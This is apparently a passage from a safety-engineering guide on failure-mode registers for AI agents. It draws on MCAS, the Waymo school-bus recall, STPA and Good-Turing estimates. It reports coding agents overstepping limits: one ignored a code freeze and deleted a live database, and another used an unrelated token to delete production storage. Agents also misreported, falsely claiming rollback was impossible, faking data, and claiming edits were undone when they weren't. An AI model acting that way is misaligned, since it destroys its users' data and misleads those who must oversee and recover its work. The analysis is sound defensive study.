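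That field has to include parts that haven't changed. The FAA's review of a modified aircraft covered the changes and the areas they affected. Boeing hadn't altered the angle-of-attack sensors, and MCAS didn't affect them, so they fell outside the review even though MCAS relied on them. JATR members recommended that the FAA also examine "areas affecting a change". In the refund example, the program that looks up the customer's account is one of these areas. It hasn't changed, but a wrong match can now send $250 to a stranger.

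A new model can make an agent more powerful without any change in its permissions. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analyse a coding agent inside a hypothetical AI company in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They point out that a model upgrade can change the agent's behaviour overnight while the monitors are still set up for the old model. They propose requiring the company to detect the mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the agent to what the existing ones can handle.

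### Stop controls that depend on recognition

Whenever a crew used the cutout switches, they worked as designed and MCAS could no longer move the stabiliser. Boeing's assessment described the switches as "available but not required" because Boeing expected pilots to manage with the column and the trim switches. KNKT rejects this view because the first Lion Air crew stopped the repeated activations only by using the cutout switches.

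A stop control is useful only once someone recognises that they need it, and MCAS activation was hard to recognise. Pilots train for a runaway stabiliser, which moves continuously. MCAS moved the stabiliser for up to about nine seconds at a time. Pilots could reverse the movement, but MCAS started again after a five-second pause. The noise of the shaking control column may also have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel. The flight 610 pilots' manual didn't describe MCAS, because Boeing had proposed leaving it out and the FAA had agreed. Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked in the background and that existing procedures covered its failure.

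An agent's stop button can have all these weaknesses. If an entry lists "the on-call engineer stops the agent" as its containment, that containment works only if the engineer sees the alert, connects it with the agent, knows where the button is and feels entitled to press it. The entry should state these assumptions and give a response time measured in a drill with ordinary staff. The first Lion Air crew's actual time was 3 minutes 40 seconds, more than 70 times the assumed three seconds. An error that large would make the estimated blast radius 70 times too small, unless a cap took effect first.

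Stopping the agent may also make recovery harder. The cutout switches disconnected the electric trim as well as MCAS, which left the pilots with a hand wheel. According to KNKT's summary of the preliminary Ethiopian findings, the crew of flight 302 confirmed that trimming by hand wasn't working, so they couldn't reverse what MCAS had already done. A team could similarly block its own recovery by revoking an agent's password in an emergency if the recovery script uses the same password. The drill should therefore continue until the system is back in a good state.

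Boeing's redesign relied less on pilots recognizing the fault. FAA (2022), the agency's summary of its review, lists the single sensor, the repeated commands after a reset and MCAS's authority as the first three safety issues. On the first two, Air101 (2019) reports that the FAA's deputy administrator, Dan Elwell, told Congress that the new MCAS would not operate if the two sensors' readings differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and that it would operate only once unless the problem had been completely resolved. Both limits work even if the pilots never identify the fault.

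### Leveson's objection and the STPA method

Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases mentioned in the Nimrod section, has a more basic objection to methods that look for failed parts. She argues that many modern accidents come from unsafe interactions between components that each work correctly, as probably happened on the Nimrod.

MCAS is a less pure case because a sensor did give false readings. But the rest of the system mostly worked as designed, and the danger came largely from how the parts interacted. MCAS responded to a high reading as Boeing intended, the pilots' corrections reset it as intended, and the warnings came on because the readings disagreed.

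Leveson's alternative is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, then draw the system as controllers that send commands to the things they control and receive feedback from them. A controller can be a program, a person or an organisation. For each command, the analysts ask when it would be unsafe and look for what could cause that. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists four ways a controller can act unsafely: it can fail to give a needed command, give one it shouldn't, give one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or apply one for the wrong length of time.

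The invented example below applies them to an agent that corrects prices in an online shop. The command is "pause sales of this product".

| Unsafe command | Example | How it could happen with every part working |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent leaves a mispriced product on sale | The agent checks each price once an hour, as designed, and the wrong price appears just after a check |
| Given wrongly | The agent pauses a product whose price is right | Staff have started a genuine discount, and nobody planned for them to tell the agent |
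| Wrong time or order | The pause takes effect after hundreds of sales | The harness gives a nightly backup priority, so the pause waits in a queue |
| Wrong duration | The agent resumes sales while some customers still see the old price | The agent waits five minutes, but the website refreshes its prices every ten |

Separate FMEAs of the agent, the harness and the website could easily miss the failure in the last row, because neither the five-minute wait nor the ten-minute refresh is a fault on its own. To prevent this failure, the agent should confirm the price on the live page before it resumes sales.

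The same questions apply to people. Of the three crews, one used the cutout late and, after a brief reconnection, left it in place. The crew of flight 610 didn't use it at all, and the Ethiopian crew used it but apparently not for long enough. An analyst considering these possibilities in 2012 would have had to ask what could lead a competent crew to each one. Assuming that pilots would respond correctly made that question easy to skip.

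### FMEA's defence

KNKT offers a good defense of FMEA, which is that Boeing never had to do one for this failure because of its severity rating. The investigators think an FMEA would have identified the single sensor as a single point of failure and given insight into how people could detect the failure and what the crew would have to do.

This argument is more persuasive about the sensor than about the pilots. An analyst filling in the worksheet would have had to state the effect of a false high reading, but could have made the same assumption that pilots would promptly trim it out. The row would then have shown a single point of failure with a manageable effect. FMEA does cover wrong operator responses, but that helps only if the analyst takes the possibility seriously.

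*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes STPA as a complement to traditional hazard analysis. The two also overlap more than the dispute suggests. The military checklist for FMEA already includes operating too early, failing to operate and failing to stop. STPA mainly adds the case where a command is carried out perfectly but the circumstances make it harmful.

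Carlucci and colleagues set FMEA aside for studying loss of control of AI, which they define as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They argue that FMEA lists the failures of individual components and is less suited to risks that emerge from how components interact. They reject fault trees for a related reason, and add that a gradual loss of control may have no clear triggering event. They also chose not to estimate probabilities, because no catastrophic loss of control has happened yet, so there is no rate to start from.

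One of their STPA findings resembles the cutout problem. A company's safety staff stop an AI agent only after it has produced harmful output. The staff may have recognised the danger but waited for slow approval, or the warning may have reached them late. The analysis draws on published safety arrangements that include a 30-minute monitoring delay.

Carlucci and colleagues' case against FMEA is reasonable but untested, since they didn't run an FMEA on the same agent to see what it would miss. Their case also applies better to hardware FMEA than to functional FMEA, which starts from what a system has to do. STPA doesn't avoid FMEA's consistency problem either. They concede that different analysts would probably find different hazards in the same sources, much as Shebl's two hospital teams did. They worked from public documents, so they can't confirm that the hazards exist at any real company,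 and they leave ranking the hazards to someone with access to operational data.

STPA is probably most useful for finding register entries that an FMEA misses. Its results fit the usual fields, with "the agent resumes sales before every customer sees the new price" as the failure mode and the two waiting times as the cause. A team short of time could start with the commands that are hardest to undo and ask when each would do harm even if everything worked.

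## Waymo and stopped school buses: a failure reported again after a fix

A failure can return even after a team has found a cause, changed the software and tested the change. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis in Austin, Texas, repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo installed a fix and filed a recall (a formal notice to the regulator of a safety defect), but its taxis then passed more stopped school buses.

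Waymo reported no collisions, but the situation was a familiar one. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm (a sign that swings out from the side of the bus), according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

### From the first report to the recall

Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September 2025 in its recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped for a bus, then drove around its front and down its left side, close to students getting off. These may be two accounts of one event, though the car slowed in one and stopped in the other.

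The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, learned of the Atlanta case from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA considered earlier similar incidents likely, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

Waymo's engineers had noticed by October that the cars were passing buses more often, and they traced the increase to a software release dated 20 August. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November.

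The Austin school district has cameras on its buses and had been sending Waymo tickets. Its lawyers counted 19 violations since the start of the school year in a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025). Five came after Waymo assured the district in writing on 5 November that software updates were in place. The district's videos of the 19 violations end on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. All five therefore happened while Waymo was still updating the fleet, and some of those cars may not have had the fix yet. The five violations are evidence that Waymo reassured the district too early, but only weak evidence that the fix didn't work.

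The later violations are stronger evidence. The district counted a 20th citation by 1 December, two weeks after Waymo updated the last car. A bus camera recorded another violation on 19 December, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026). *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district's count had reached 23 when federal accident investigators at the NTSB opened their own inquiry on 23 January 2026. By early March the district had issued 25 tickets, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

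Waymo decided on 2 December to conduct a recall and filed the report on 10 December. It owned all 3,067 recalled vehicles and had already updated them, so the recall documented a repair that Waymo considered finished.

### The recall report as a register entry

Most of the recall report fits the fields of a failure-mode register.

| Field | What Waymo reported |
|---|---|
| Identifier | 25E084 |
| Failure mode | A car that has stopped or is stopping for a school bus drives on while the bus still has its lights flashing or stop arm out |
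| Cause | The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The software then wrongly calculated that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved it out of the way |
| Effect | A higher risk of collision; no collisions so far |
| Severity | No rating |
| Detection signal | Field monitoring found the first case; a rise in the rate of such cases led to the cause. No threshold |
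| Blast radius | 3,067 vehicles, all with the defect; 12 related citations |
| Containment | The systems that avoid people and vehicles kept working. No limit on when or where the cars drove |
| Rollback | None: Waymo installed a newer version and didn't discuss returning to the one before August |
| Tests | "Successful validation", with no further details |
| Owner | Two safety committees; no named person |

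The description of the cause is unusually good. It names a change that an engineer could find in the code and explains why an old feature, getting out of the way of buses, became dangerous only after that change. (The form has a separate box for the cause, which Waymo left empty.)

The tests field is much weaker. An engineer who reads "successful validation" can't tell which scenes Waymo tested, how many times, or what counted as a pass. A week before the filing, NHTSA had asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) for every relevant test, with its measures, criteria and findings. It also asked how many stopped school buses each car had encountered and what part human assistants played. Waymo may have answered privately, and a recall form has no box for most of this. A register entry with the same gaps would still be of little use to the next engineer who had to change the software.

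Without a detection threshold, nobody can judge whether Waymo reacted quickly. It began installing the fix 44 days after the first known case and finished 56 days after it. Austin's lawyers put the rate there at 1.5 violations a week, which would come to 12 over those eight weeks. A threshold of two passes in a week across the whole fleet would probably have brought in engineers sooner, but with some false alarms.

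The tickets were also a detection signal. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the school district's police, told The Texas Tribune that Waymo must have known what its cars were doing because it had paid every ticket on time. The payments show that the tickets reached someone who could pay them, but they may not have reached anyone who could change the software. In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo credits its own monitoring with finding the defect. If the tickets went no further than the accounts department, they were a missed warning, like Knight Capital's 97 unread emails.

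The containment field could have listed a restriction that worked even if no one understood the cause. In its letter, the school district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Four days later, NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) whether Waymo had suspended operations during those hours. Waymo refused the district's request.

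Waymo had an argument for refusing to pause. Human drivers pass stopped buses too, and Waymo's safety board considered how often they do before it decided on the recall. A pause might not have made the streets safer if it had put more people behind the wheel. But a human driver who gets a ticket tends not to reoffend, as Pickford pointed out, while every Waymo car with the faulty release could repeat the same mistake. Keeping the cars away from known bus stops at those hours might have been a reasonable compromise.

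### How well the fix worked

Austin's figures suggest that the fix helped but did not end the violations. The school district recorded 19 in roughly 12 weeks up to 14 November. From then until early March, it issued six more tickets in about 13 school weeks, so the weekly rate fell by around two-thirds. The drop could partly reflect fewer encounters between Waymo cars and school buses, but only Waymo can count those.

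In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the recall's remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Austin counted 19 incidents before the fix and six after, but NHTSA's inquiry isn't limited to Austin, and its definition also includes passing a bus that is only preparing to load. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, adds that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

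Most incidents could also fall after the fix even if it helped a lot, because the period after it was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete. If NHTSA then counted incidents over another 35 school weeks, most would fall in the second period even if the weekly rate had dropped by two-thirds. The query therefore confirms that cars kept passing buses after the fix, but it isn't evidence that the fix did nothing.

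Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March. If so, its cars went about 20 school weeks without one. At the winter rate, Austin alone would have issued about nine in that time. If the districts were still watching as closely, the difference is too large to be luck. Something Waymo did after the recall may have mattered more than the recall's software fix, but Waymo has not published what that was.

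### Why a fix can pass its tests and the failure recur

After Waymo's fix, the software no longer prioritized getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. Such a fix works only if the software correctly detects the bus and recognizes that its signals are on.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a bus that was picking up students in Austin. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles, presumably with human drivers, passed the same bus.

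The car behaved as it had in September, but the cause was different. A test that replayed the September scenes would have correctly passed, because the defect Waymo had identified may well have been gone.

Some of the earlier violations may also have had other causes. Waymo linked 12 citations to the August release, at least seven fewer than Austin had recorded by 14 November, though it may not have matched every ticket to its data. Atlanta's schools told Blad that they had recorded nine violations since May 2025, and any that occurred before the August release can't have come from it. If a third of the cases did have other causes, even a perfect fix for the August change would have left those causes in place.

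A team can reduce this problem by testing the range of scenes that could produce the behaviour. Suppose a car can approach a bus from three directions, on two kinds of road, in four kinds of light, with five patterns of flashing lamps. Other cars may or may not be passing the bus, and a remote assistant may or may not answer correctly. These conditions give 3 × 2 × 4 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 480 scenes. Replaying 20 reported incidents would cover at most 20 of these, and probably fewer because reported incidents tend to resemble one another.

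Engineers don't have to run all 480, because many failures need only one or two conditions, and about 20 well-chosen scenes can include every possible pair. Light patterns were evidently worth including. Waymo told The Independent that it had since worked with the Austin district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions".

The expected result should describe the behaviour and leave out the cause, for example "the car stays where it is until the bus has retracted its stop arm". The test can then inject a wrong answer from the remote assistant as a fault. To pass, the car would have to reject a "No" that contradicted its own cameras, or ask a second person. A bus with a broken stop arm could then hold up the car indefinitely, so the entry also needs a way for someone to release the car.

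Likewise, if an agent sends a customer two invoices because the first attempt timed out, the regression test should check for any second invoice. A test of timeouts alone would miss the case where two copies of the agent pick up the same task.

### Whether adding entries one at a time converges

Waymo's next recalls concerned different situations. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed in May, Waymo reported that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a fast road. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in July, it reported that they might drive at speed into freeway construction zones. Waymo gave two causes for the construction-zone problem, one of which was that the software wrongly prioritized avoiding other hazards.

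That resembles the school bus defect, where the software also ranked two goals in the wrong order. If engineers had asked in December which other goals could override a duty to stop, they might have found the construction zone failure themselves, though they would have been less likely to find the flooded lane failure that way. A team that fixes each new failure will have a longer list every year, but the list may be no closer to complete.

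Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, argues that fixing surprises one by one may never make a car safe enough. Suppose a fleet meets one dangerous surprise per million miles, and every kind of surprise is equally common. If there are only 10 kinds, engineers will soon see and fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, a fleet that drives two million miles a week will meet about 100 surprises a year, and almost every one will be new. After ten years of perfect fixes, the engineers would have removed about 1% of the danger.

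Real failures probably include a few common kinds and a great many rare ones. If the rare kinds together make up a large share of the total, the distribution is called heavy-tailed, and fixes bring quick progress at first but very little later. Koopman concludes that developers also have to show what a car does when it encounters something it doesn't recognise, and track how often new surprises occur.

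Resilience engineering studies how systems cope with events that nobody planned for, and its researchers attribute part of that ability to people. Richard Cook, a doctor who studied accidents, argued that complex systems always contain faults and keep running largely because the people who work in them constantly adapt. David Woods, a founder of the field, adds that every system has limits and will fail suddenly near them unless it has some spare capacity to draw on.

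An incident in Austin on 1 March 2026 supports this view. A Waymo car blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting. A police officer got into the car and drove it into a garage within two minutes of arriving, and officials told The Texas Tribune that the delay hadn't significantly hindered the response. A local transport campaigner pointed out that police couldn't have done this four years earlier. The officer didn't need to know why the car had stopped, so the same ability would help with a failure that no register contains.

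The wrong answer on 12 January is evidence on the other side, because a person made that mistake. Woods and Cook could fairly reply that people adapt well only if they have time, a good view of the situation and the authority to act. A person answering a yes-or-no question from another state has little of these. This suggests that a register needs one general entry for "the agent does something that no other entry describes". The entry would include a person who may stop the agent without giving a reason, and a spending or permission limit that applies whatever the cause.

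The list is still useful, because known failures do a great deal of avoidable harm. Even learner drivers know about stopping for school buses, so Waymo could have known to test for it. The Nimrod's hazard log had an entry for its fire risk, and Knight's engineers had once built the limit that their router lacked in 2012. A team that neglects known failures because unknown ones matter more will have accidents that it could easily have prevented.

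Koopman's argument is also stronger for causes than for behaviours. A car might drive past a stopped bus for thousands of reasons, but "drives past a stopped bus" is one entry, and a low speed limit beside any stopped bus would reduce the harm in every case. Entries for behaviours shorten the tail but can't remove it, because some behaviours will be new too.

### The Good-Turing estimate of what is missing

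How much a register is missing depends on the system, and a team can estimate it from its own records. The method comes from the mathematician Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. It estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a kind that isn't on the list:

chance of an unlisted kind ≈ failure modes seen exactly once ÷ all failures seen

Suppose a team has recorded 120 failures of its agent and sorted them into failure modes, 18 of which have occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is 18/120, or 15%.

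This works because, if the failures happened in random order, each of the 120 was equally likely to come last. The last failure would have been new to the team only if its failure mode appears nowhere among the other 119, which is true of exactly 18 failures. It therefore had an 18 in 120 chance of being new, and the next failure will have almost the same chance.

Let *pᵢ* be the probability that a failure is of kind *i*. The chance that failure number *n* is the first of kind *i* is *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing this over all kinds gives the chance that failure *n* is of a new kind. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once in *n* failures is *n* times the same sum, so dividing that number by *n* gives the estimate.

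The estimate doesn't depend on the length of the register. Two teams might each have 40 entries and 120 recorded failures. If two of the first team's failure modes have occurred exactly once, its estimate is under 2%. If 30 of the second team's have, its estimate is 25%. A fall from 15% to 5% as failures accumulate suggests that the list is converging, whereas Koopman's heavy tail would keep the estimate near 15%.

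The estimate doesn't measure how many kinds of failure are missing or how harmful they are. It is also rough for small samples. If another 10 failure modes in the example had occurred exactly twice, the usual margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way, so the true figure could be between 5% and 25%.

It also depends on several assumptions that agents often violate:

- The failures have to be independent. If one misleading file trips up 50 copies of an agent, the team should count that as one failure. Otherwise the total rises by 50 and the estimate looks much too good.
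- The team has to notice failures of every kind. A failure that sets off no alarm never enters the count, however often it occurs.
- The team has to sort failures consistently. If Waymo filed every case under "passes a stopped school bus", the January case would be a repeat. If it sorted them by cause, the wrong answer from the remote assistant would be a new kind, and the estimate would rise.
- The probabilities have to stay the same. Even a successful fix changes them. If the team halves the rate of its known failures and leaves the rest alone, the unlisted share rises from 15% to about 26%, although the agent has become safer. Dividing the 18 by the number of runs instead avoids this confusion. In 6,000 runs, it gives about three new kinds of failure per 1,000 runs.

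A model update violates the last assumption most severely, because it can make rare failures common and create kinds of failure that were impossible before. Waymo's cars were programmed to keep out of the way of buses before August 2025, but the defect appeared only when a release changed the cars' predictions. Nobody could have estimated the chance of that defect by counting failures under the older software.

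After an update, the team should therefore keep its old entries and their tests but restart the count. While the new count is small, the team can check the old estimate against the share of the new version's failures that have no entry. If the estimate was 15%, about three of the first 20 failures should have no entry. If nine have none, the register describes the previous model better than the current one.

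## Coding agents that deleted production data: what could be undone

In July 2025 and April 2026, AI coding agents deleted the production databases (the live data that customers rely on) of two small companies. Both companies got their data back, but their founders at first believed much of it was permanently lost. Spending caps and automatic stops, which could have limited Knight Capital's losses, would have done little in the second case because a single command did all the damage. The outcome depended on what people could undo and whether they knew they could undo it.

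### The Replit deletion

Replit lets people build apps by telling an AI agent what they want. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, had been building an app with it for nine days. According to SaaStr, the agent then deleted a database of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* dates the deletion to 18 July 2025.

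Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but nothing in Replit enforced the freeze. The app also used one database for both testing and live use, which Lemkin hadn't realised. When some queries returned no results, the agent ran destructive commands on that database.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he couldn't roll back. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. SaaStr explains that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation, so it had no good basis for either claim.

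Accounts of the recovery differ. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while Slashdot's *Replit Wiped Production Database, Faked Data to Cover Bugs, SaaStr Founder Says* reports that the rollback worked after all. The AI Incident Database lists "significant data loss", but SaaStr describes the recovery as successful and is probably the better source, since it owned the data.

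A false statement that recovery is impossible should have its own register entry, because someone who believes it may start again from nothing and overwrite data they could have saved. The defence is a set of recovery steps that people have tested and can read without asking the agent.

Replit's rollback also returned the whole app to an earlier checkpoint, discarding all later changes, including the user's own. A checkpoint can itself contain errors. TechTarget quotes Lemkin's complaint from 17 July that the agent had been creating fake data to cover up bugs. If any of that data was in the database, a checkpoint from that day would have restored it along with the real records.

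Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". The company introduced separate development and production databases, a one-click restore, and a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything. It also gave the agent access to its documentation. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode enforces a code freeze. The separate databases are the most useful change because they protect live data even when the agent ignores an instruction. Replit now connects the agent's sessions to the development database and the published app to the production one.

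### The PocketOS deletion

A coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to Friday 24 April 2026. The agent came from the software company Cursor and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when a login credential didn't match. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume (a unit of disk storage) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion took nine seconds and used an access token the agent took from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could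 also delete storage.

When Crane asked the agent why, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the action. The agent also quoted a rule against running destructive Git commands unless the user requests them. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, so the rule didn't literally cover a command to a hosting company.

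Crane then found that the backups had also been deleted. Railway kept a volume's backups in the same volume, and its *Backups* documentation warns that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." The latest backup he could restore was three months old. On Saturday, his customers had no record of the bookings when people arrived to collect cars. He spent the day helping them rebuild the records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

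Railway restored the data on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say the restoration came 30 minutes after they got in touch. Crane says he had publicly messaged Cooper within 10 minutes of the deletion, and had an initial reply. It still took him more than 30 hours to find out that the data could be restored.

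According to Railway's account, given by Mahmoud Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's dashboard delayed every volume deletion by 48 hours, but its API deleted volumes immediately. The API call also made the backups look unavailable to the customer. Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, though neither company makes clear whether the restored data came from those or from the ordinary backups.

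Eleven days earlier, antjanlaban (2026) had reported in *Postgress volume lost*, on Railway's support forum, deleting the wrong production volume through the same API call, and had asked for any surviving copy. An employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour delay applied only to the dashboard, but didn't mention disaster backups. The forum later marked the thread as solved because of inactivity. Railway added the delay to its API only after the PocketOS deletion. A team following the FRACAS rule would have kept the first report open until someone had fixed and tested the API.

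### Who could delete the backups

The table compares the two cases.

| | SaaStr and Replit | PocketOS and Railway |
|---|---|---|
| How the agent reached live data | Its normal connection to a shared database | A token from an unrelated file |
| Nearest backup | Checkpoints that included the database | Backups in the deleted volume |
| Did the deletion affect the backups? | No, although the agent claimed that it had | Yes, as far as the customer could see |
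| Why recovery was delayed | The agent's false statement | The customer couldn't see or restore the surviving copies |
| Result | Data recovered, according to SaaStr | Data recovered on the second day after the deletion |

A backup in the same volume as the data lets a team restore an earlier version after a bad edit, but it disappears if the volume is lost. For each backup, the team's register should list the credentials that can delete it. If one credential can delete both the data and the backup, the blast radius includes both, so the safest backup is one the agent cannot reach.

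A backup that only the hosting company can restore also offers uncertain protection. PocketOS was lucky to have the disaster backups, but it couldn't have confidently listed them in a register beforehand, because it didn't know whether Railway would use them for a customer's mistake or how long that would take. Crane now wants hosting companies to publish recovery times. Until they do, a cautious team would keep its own copy with a different company and practise restoring it.

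### How often people report such failures

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, looked for similar failures in public reports about coding tools. They collected 16,586 issues from the GitHub pages of 13 models and tools and used three language models to narrow these to 789. They checked those by hand and confirmed 547 safety failures that occurred during ordinary work, without an attacker.

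Of these, 134 involved destructive operations, such as an agent deleting 3,421 lines of working code, and 170 led to data loss. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 (60%) as high or critical. They found no work on destructive operations among 185 research papers about the safety of AI-written code.

These figures don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many times people ran the tools without a problem. People are also more likely to report a lost database than a clumsy edit, so severe failures probably make up less than 60% of failures in everyday use. The automatic filter may also have missed some cases.

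In 86 of the 547 cases, the agent claimed to have done something without evidence that it had. Some of these cases may also have involved a destructive operation. One developer told an agent to add code without changing any existing code, but it edited a configuration file and then repeatedly claimed to have reversed the edit when it hadn't. Replit's agent made the opposite mistake and said that a rollback was impossible when it worked. Neither kind of statement belongs in a register as evidence, so a program or a person has to compare the restored files with the originals.

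### Classes of reversibility

Researchers often classify an agent's actions by whether someone can undo them. A theory cited in *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) grades actions as idempotent (repeating the action changes nothing further), reversible, compensable or irreversible. A rollback field is more useful if it classifies actions by what a person would have to do afterward and treats time limits as a separate class.

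| Class | Example | What the register entry needs |
|---|---|---|
| Restored from a snapshot | The agent overwrites a file that has saved versions | Where the snapshot is, its age, who can delete it and how to restore it |
| Undone only within a time window | The agent deletes a volume that the host keeps for 48 hours | The length of the window and the time people would take to notice |
| Offset by a compensating action | The agent charges a customer twice | The refund procedure, who may approve it and what it doesn't repair |
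| Final | The agent publishes a customer's home address, or deletes the only copy of a file | What prevents the action, since nothing reverses it |

The class depends on both the action and how the agent performs it. Before the PocketOS deletion, Railway allowed 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in the dashboard, but no time to undo one made through the API. An engineer who tested the undo button in the dashboard would have put the deletion in the wrong class for an agent using the API, so the test has to use the same interface as the agent.

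A recovery window is useful only if someone notices the failure before it closes. If an agent deletes a volume at 4 p.m. on a Friday, a 48-hour window closes on Sunday afternoon, before most office staff return. Some failures take much longer to notice. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that set up a $375-a-month database for a small set of test data. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill. Railway's dashboard handles this problem well by emailing a restoration link when someone deletes a volume, though the email should go to someone who reads it at weekends.

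### Why an internal undo doesn't recall an email or a payment

A database can undo a change because it controls every copy of the data. It keeps the old values until the change is final and discards the new ones if something goes wrong. But once an agent sends an email, a copy is on someone else's server, and the recipient may already have read it. A payment changes a bank's records, which the sender can't restore from a snapshot.

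An agent's task often involves several such systems. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) gives the example of a task that edits local files, adds records to a database, changes settings and calls a web service. It proposes attaching the same identifier to everything the task does, so that a controlling program can find each change and reverse it, using a snapshot if one exists and a compensating action if not. Open questions include whether to undo a whole task or only part of it. If two agents have written to the same system, undoing one agent's changes must not erase the other's.

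Restoring a system's data can cause new harm outside the system. Suppose an agent emails an invoice at 10:05 and records this in a database. At 10:30, an engineer restores the database to its state at 10:00. This erases the record of the email, so the agent sends the invoice again. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes research on this problem, including cases where a restoration brings back a permission that should have expired.

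PocketOS had this kind of mismatch after it restored the three-month-old backup. Its newest customers were missing from the database, but the payment company Stripe still had them on file and kept billing them. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks. When Railway recovered the full database on Sunday, any bookings staff had entered since the deletion would have needed merging into it.

### Compensating actions in practice

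In computer science, a saga is a sequence of steps, each with a compensating action that offsets it. If a step fails, the program runs the compensating actions for the earlier steps in reverse order. The term comes from a 1987 paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem.

Suppose an agent reserves a van, charges a deposit and emails the customer a confirmation, then finds that the van is being repaired. It sends a correction, refunds the deposit and cancels the reservation, in that order. The correction is the most urgent step because the customer may be about to leave home. Even after all three steps, the customer has read a false confirmation and may wait days for the refund, and the company may not get its card fee back.

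A compensating action can go wrong too. A refund that runs twice gives away money, and an agent with permission to issue refunds can issue the wrong ones. Refunds therefore need a limit and their own entry in the failure-mode register. The program should also record finished compensating actions where restoring the database won't erase them.

Outside records can also help with recovery, as they did for PocketOS's customers. A rollback field can list the outside systems that hold copies of the same data, such as the payment company and the staff calendars. These rarely contain everything, so it helps to know beforehand which parts of a booking someone could rebuild from them.

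### Data lost and time lost

Database engineers set two targets for recovery. The recovery point objective is how much recent data a company can tolerate losing, and the recovery time objective is how long it can tolerate being without the system. *Always-On Agents* notes that research on agents' memory hasn't adopted these measures. It finds that researchers often propose rollback mechanisms but almost never measure how well they work.

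Suppose an online shop takes 40 orders an hour, backs up its database every hour and needs two hours to restore it. An agent deletes the database at 14:50. Staff start restoring the 14:00 backup at 15:20, and the shop reopens at 17:20.

- **Data lost:** the shop loses the 50 minutes of records between 14:00 and 14:50, or about 33 orders.
- **Time lost:** the shop is closed for two and a half hours, from 14:50 to 17:20, and can't take about 100 further orders.

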